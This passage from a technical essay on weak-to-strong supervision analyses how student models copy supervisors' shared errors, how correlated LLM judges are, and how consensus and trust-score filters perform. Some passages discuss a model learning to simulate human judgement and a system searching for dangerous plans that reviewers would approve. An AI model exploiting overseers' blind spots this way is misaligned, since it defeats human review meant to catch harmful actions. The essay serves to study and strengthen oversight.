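Random label flips need a different baseline because a flip always points away from the truth. For yes-or-no labels with a flip rate of η, and a student that can express the truth, the expected copied share is

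η + (1 − η)d/N

At a flip rate of 18%, this is about 19%, most of which is the harmless shrinkage described earlier. A researcher who compared human labelling errors only with d/N could mistake this shrinkage for a learned human bias. A fairer test would compare human errors with random flips at the same rate, or first remove the part of e that is proportional to the truth.

Labels from two people for each input would let us separate systematic errors, which both people share, from individual ones. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two columns of errors. If the individual parts are independent, they cancel on average in the inner product of e₁ and e₂, which then estimates the squared size of the shared error. The inner product of Pe₁ and Pe₂ likewise estimates the squared size of the part of the shared error that the student would copy.

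The result depends on where the researcher draws the boundary of the dominant subspace, so it would be best to report it for a range of d, or for the soft filter at several penalties. To check the result, the researcher could train one student on human labels and another on reliable answers. The mean squared difference between their predictions on new inputs should match the predicted copied error. If full fine-tuning produced a much larger difference, the student may have learned new features for human errors.

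CIFAR-10 already has the labels needed for a first attempt, but a better test for oversight would use questions on which most people confidently choose the same wrong answer while experts can establish the right one. Burns and colleagues suggest another way to get such data, by having third graders supervise today's strongest models.

### Rare but costly mistakes

A small copied share can still include the mistakes that matter most. Suppose reviewers misjudge 10% of the actions an AI system proposes. Almost all of these mistakes are harmless, but the reviewers also approve some dangerous actions that look fine, and these make up 0.1% of all actions. A student that copies every dangerous mistake and none of the harmless ones has a copied share of only 1%. It is 99.9% accurate, and its PGR is 0.99 if the strong ceiling is perfect, but it still approves every dangerous action that the reviewers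 would have approved.

The share of mistakes that the same student copies rises from 1% to 91% if we weight mistakes by harm and count each dangerous one 1,000 times as much as a slip.

A kernel student would tend to filter out a rare mistake that had nothing in common with other cases. For example, a feature that equals 1 on 0.1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere has a mean square of 0.001. With a penalty of 0.01, the student would copy less than 1% of the squared error along that feature.

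Many rare mistakes, though, come from a common habit. For example, people who judge plans by camera footage apply the same rule to every plan, and it usually gives the right answer. A student can learn that rule from the whole dataset and then repeat its mistakes in the few cases where the camera misleads. The direct translator and the human simulator differ only in those cases, so their average accuracy may be almost the same.

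Such cases can also become much more common once a system searches for plans that people will approve. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is good, one in 1,000 is dangerous but looks good, and the rest are visibly bad. A reporter that simulates human judgement is wrong about only 0.1% of all plans, but half of the plans it approves are dangerous.

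## Can copied errors be found or removed without true labels?

Developers need reliable answers to measure the copied share, but they use weak supervisors because they have few such answers. They usually do have many unlabelled inputs, and they can compare several supervisors' answers to the same input, or a supervisor's answers with its student's. Li and Cai work out what developers can and can't learn from these comparisons.

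A supervisor's label is the truth plus an error, f + e. If we add any function h to the truth and subtract it from every supervisor's error, all the labels stay the same, because (f + h) + (e − h) = f + e. For example, ten raters who all score long reviews one point too high give the same labels as ten accurate raters in a world where long reviews really are one point more favourable. Comparing supervisors with each other can't reveal a shared error either, because the difference between two supervisors' labels is e₁ − e₂, and any error they share cancels out.

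Comparing a supervisor with its own student has a similar limit. At best, the misfit between them measures how much of the supervisor's error the student has filtered out. The error that the student copied is in the part where the two agree, mixed with the truth.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Li and Cai give an example in which this missing information reverses the right decision. Each input consists of three fair coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The student can express u and z but not v. Two supervisors give the labels

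g₁ = 2u + z + v

g₂ = −2u + z − v

The truth is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other. The inputs, the labels and any student trained on them are the same in both. A student trained on the first supervisor predicts 2u + z in both worlds.

| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| First supervisor's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Its student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |
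| Best weights on the two supervisors | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

If the first supervisor gets weight t in the mixture and the second gets 1 − t, the student predicts (4t − 2)u + z. In the first world the coefficient of u should be ½, so the best t is 5/8. In the second it should be −½, so the best t is 3/8.

Collecting more unlabelled data or training more students to compare doesn't help. Li and Cai prove that any method without true labels gets the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. A method that chooses weights without true labels has an expected excess error of at least 0.25 in one of them, and equal weights give 0.25.

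If the student is known to be able to express the truth, the gain equals the misfit, which can be measured without true labels. But this knowledge doesn't determine the best weights. For example, if the truth could be either ½u or −½u, both of which the student can express, the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other.

### What a panel of supervisors averages away

Developers often use several supervisors in the hope that their mistakes will cancel. Suppose each has a squared error of 1, of which 0.4 comes from an error they all share and 0.6 from an error unrelated to anyone else's. The average of m supervisors has a squared error of

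0.4 + 0.6/m

Suppose each supervisor's error has a shared part with mean square 0.4 and an independent part with mean square 0.6. Averaging the labels of nine supervisors leaves a mean squared error of 0.47, and averaging a hundred leaves 0.41. The average squared disagreement between any two supervisors is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and it would be the same if they shared no error or if the shared error were ten times as large.

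A student filters out errors outside its subspace, while averaging reduces errors that supervisors don't share, so the two can be combined. If half of each kind of error lies in the student's subspace, a student trained on one supervisor copies 0.5, made up of 0.2 shared error and 0.3 independent error. A student trained on the average of nine supervisors copies 0.2 + 0.3/9, or about 0.23. Adding more supervisors cannot bring this below 0.2, the shared error that the student can express.

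The panel's effective number of votes is m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. Here ρ is 0.4, so the nine supervisors are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones.

Real AI judges are close to this invented panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

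Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of sentences and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two chatbot replies. The fourth column shows the estimated accuracy of the majority vote if the judges had erred independently. For the sentence tasks, the estimate accounts for some items being harder than others.

| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent | Effective votes |
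|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication between sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Implication between sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| More plausible of two explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Better chatbot reply (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On the main task, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Part of this came from a shared habit, as about half of the confusions on those items were judges seeing a contradiction where the annotators hadn't. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Using different developers didn't provide much independence, since each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step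 by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Kohli also estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the sentence tasks. The estimate is less encouraging for human supervision than it looks, because the standard of correctness is the majority opinion of the same people. A mistake that most of them share counts as the right answer, so the estimate excludes the kind of human error that worries us most. Kohli also didn't train students on the judges' labels, so the results measure shared error in the labels, not how much of it a student would copy.

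### The most useful supervisor for a given student

The number of effective votes measures how accurate the combined labels are, which can be a poor guide to what the student learns. Li and Cai give a small example with two directions, u inside the student's subspace and v outside it. The first supervisor's error is u + v, which has a squared size of 2. The student copies only the u part, so the copied error is 1.

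Suppose we add a second supervisor whose error is u − v. It is as accurate as the first, and averaging their labels cancels v and halves the squared error. The student does not improve, because it would have filtered out v anyway and both supervisors share the error u.

Suppose the second supervisor's error is 2v instead. Its squared error is 4, twice the first supervisor's, and giving it any positive share of the weight makes the labels less accurate. But a student trained only on its labels copies no error.

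The most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher, and the supervisor that most improves a panel's accuracy may not help the student at all. This is why accuracy predicted a supervisor's value so weakly in Li and Cai's simulations with structured errors. A developer needs some information about the truth to distinguish supervisors that help the student from those that only improve the panel's accuracy.

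### What a few true labels can do

The amount of missing information is often small. For two students with predictions s₁ and s₂, the difference between their squared errors is

‖s₁‖² − ‖s₂‖² − 2⟨f, s₁ − s₂⟩

The first two terms depend only on the students' predictions, so we can estimate them from unlabelled inputs. The truth appears only in the last term, as an inner product with a known function. We estimate this inner product by averaging the true label times s₁ − s₂ over the labelled inputs. The gain has the same form, with the supervisor's labels in place of one student's predictions. This is close to grading both models on the labelled inputs, except that we use unlabelled inputs to estimate the first two terms.

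In the two-world example, one accurate label is enough to identify the world, because the true answer multiplied by v is positive (0.5 or 1.5) in the first world and negative (−0.5 or −1.5) in the second.

In general, choosing weights for m supervisors requires at most m − 1 inner products, however many features the student has. Li and Cai prove that with n true labels, the chosen weights give an expected excess error over the best weights of about

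σ²d/n

where d is the number of unresolved directions and σ² is the noise variance in the true labels. They also prove that no method can do better than this rate in general, apart from a constant factor. Their simplest estimator needs a larger σ², because the variation in the truth itself acts as noise unless the developer first subtracts a good guess.

For nine supervisors, d is at most 8. With a noise variance of 0.25 and 200 true labels, the excess error is about 0.01. A student with 50 features trained directly on those 200 labels would have an error from noise of about 0.08.

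However, choosing weights only finds the best mixture of the available supervisors. If all nine share the same error, every mixture has it too, because the weights add up to one. In the panel above, the student would copy a shared error of 0.2, so it would do better to learn from the 200 true labels alone. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, with a 50-feature student and a truth that lay mostly along a few strong directions, a well-tuned regression on true labels alone did better than ordinary weak supervision once it had a few dozen labels.

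Knowing how the supervisors learned can reduce d. Suppose each one fitted unlimited true labels by least squares, using features we know. Its answers are then the projection of the truth onto those features, so we know that part of the truth exactly. The only unknown part is what no supervisor can express, their shared blind spot. d then measures how far the differences between the candidate students extend into that blind spot, and it can be a fraction. Nobody can write down an equation relating human supervisors' answers to the truth, so for them d stays at its full value.

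A developer can also use true labels to test for a suspected bias. In the earlier example, the supervisor's label was 0.6y + 0.49ζ, where y is the review's tone, which is also the true answer, and ζ is the review's length. To find the length bias, we subtract the true answer from each label, multiply by length and average. With 100 accurately labelled reviews, the result is 0.49 with a standard error of 0.08, which is clear evidence of a bias. The developer can then subtract the estimated bias from the labels before training. This works for any copied error along a direction that someone thought to test. Li and Cai leave out methods that use true labels to correct a student as well as to weight its supervisors.

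Errors on rare kinds of input are harder to find because a random sample may contain no inputs of that kind. If a kind of input has frequency p, a random sample of n inputs contains none of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In an earlier example, dangerous actions made up 0.1% of all actions. For these, this probability is 82% with 200 labels and 37% with 1,000, and it takes about 3,000 labels to reduce it to 5%.

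A developer also can't always tell from the supervisors' and students' predictions how many labels will be enough. Li and Cai construct pairs of problems in which all the inner products between these predictions are the same but the kinds of input differ in frequency. Suppose there are 16 kinds and 160 noise-free labels. If the kinds are equally common, their formula gives an expected error from missed kinds of less than 0.001. If together they make up only 1% of inputs, the expected error is more than 14 out of a possible 16. The true values in this second problem are very large on the rare inputs, so it resembles a case where a mistake is rare but very serious.

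The analysis covers only true labels for randomly drawn inputs. A developer who has some idea which inputs people get wrong could ask experts to label those, which would avoid most of the problem.

### Methods that rely on agreement or confidence

A method that uses only inputs, weak labels and model predictions gives the same result in both of Li and Cai's worlds. It can help only if some assumption about the errors is true. For example, the confidence loss and retraining on high-confidence examples both assume that the student learns the truth before it learns the supervisor's mistakes.

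Methods for panels commonly assume that supervisors err independently once the right answer is fixed. The Dawid–Skene method (1979) uses this assumption to estimate each supervisor's reliability from patterns of agreement. On Kohli's main task, it gave 70.7% accuracy, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. At best, it improved accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, on the task with two explanations. Reweighting can't do much when the judges make the same mistakes. Even weighting them by their accuracy, which requires true answers, never added more than 0.2 percentage points.

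Consensus filtering makes a similar assumption and discards labels on which supervisors disagree. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model that scores each step of a written argument about how switching off one gene affects another. The filter rates a label highly if the supervisors agree on that step and tend to agree on similar steps.

Filtering labels by how well labellers agree on a step and its neighbours removes many random mistakes, but it works poorly on systematic errors because they recur on similar steps. If all the labellers share such an error, they agree on the step and its neighbours, so the wrong label gets the highest possible score.

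Suppose that out of 1,000 labels, 100 are wrong because of a shared mistake and another 100 are wrong because of individual slips. The labellers disagree on 200 of the labels, including all the slips but none of the shared mistakes. Discarding those 200 raises the accuracy of the labels from 80% to 87.5%, but it also raises the share with the shared mistake from 10% to 12.5%.

Chan and colleagues tested the scoring model by having it pick the best of eight arguments about a cell type absent from its training data. It reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 64.5% with 100,000 arguments selected by consensus, and 64.0% with all 351,000. Training on only the steps with the highest consensus, about 62% of the labels, gave about 64%. Filtering greatly reduced the training data but hardly changed the score. On a different biology task, the selected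 data raised the score from 87.4% to about 89%, but when another model wrote the arguments, it lowered the score from 70.6% to between 68.4% and 69.7%.

The labellers in this experiment used the correct final answers, though the filter didn't. One Qwen3 model, run with three different prompts, saw the correct final answer when judging a step. Several smaller Qwen3 models judged a step by whether their own continuations from it reached that answer. Chan and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it assumes that the consensus score equals the probability that a label is right. Kohli's judges violate that assumption when they agree unanimously on a wrong label. Labellers from a single model family probably share some systematic errors, but Chan and colleagues didn't measure these or test whether the filter removed them.

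### A filter that learns from true answers

*Trust Functions* adds information about the truth by using a general-knowledge test with known answers. On that test, the researchers trained a small network to predict, from a weak model's internal activations, whether the model's answer was right. They then used the network to score the weak model's labels on five other multiple-choice tests, and trained strong students only on the labels with the highest trust scores. The table gives average accuracy for two of the students. Every row after the first uses the same number of training examples.

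| Training data | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 77.3% |
| Random weak labels | 74.7% | 83.8% |
| Weak labels on which two weak models agree | 76.7% | 82.9% |
| Weak labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% | 84.9% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 85.2% |

For OLMo2-13B, choosing labels by agreement recovered 39% of the improvement from true labels, and the trust scores recovered 96%. For Qwen3-8B, labels chosen by agreement were worse than random ones. We would expect this if two weak models often agree on the same wrong answers, but the researchers didn't check how often that happened.

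The filter may also help by choosing easier examples. On chess puzzles, where it was trained on other puzzles with known solutions, it tended to keep puzzles with low difficulty ratings, and about 95% of the labels it kept were correct. When the researchers selected weak labels at random but matched the filter's mix of difficulty, smaller students recovered part of the benefit, but the two largest did no better than with weak labels selected without matching.

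Such filtering could make a large difference to a student that can represent both the truth and what people believe. In the earlier ridge regression example, the student gave people's wrong answers when 5% of its labels were wrong, but gave correct answers when only 1% were. A filter that caught four fifths of the mistakes would therefore be enough to change what the student learned, even if it didn't supply the right answers for the examples it removed.

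The errors in these experiments were systematic in the sense that a trained model repeats its mistakes, but the researchers didn't plant errors with a known pattern or measure how much of the weak models' error the students could represent. The filter also became less reliable when they moved it from one kind of task to another, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. That would be a problem for oversight if reliable answers exist only for tasks unlike the ones people misjudge.

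The paper leaves noisy human labels to future research. A filter for human mistakes would need training examples in which people are wrong and someone has established the right answer. If the "true" answers came from people with the same misconception, the filter would learn to treat that misconception as correct.
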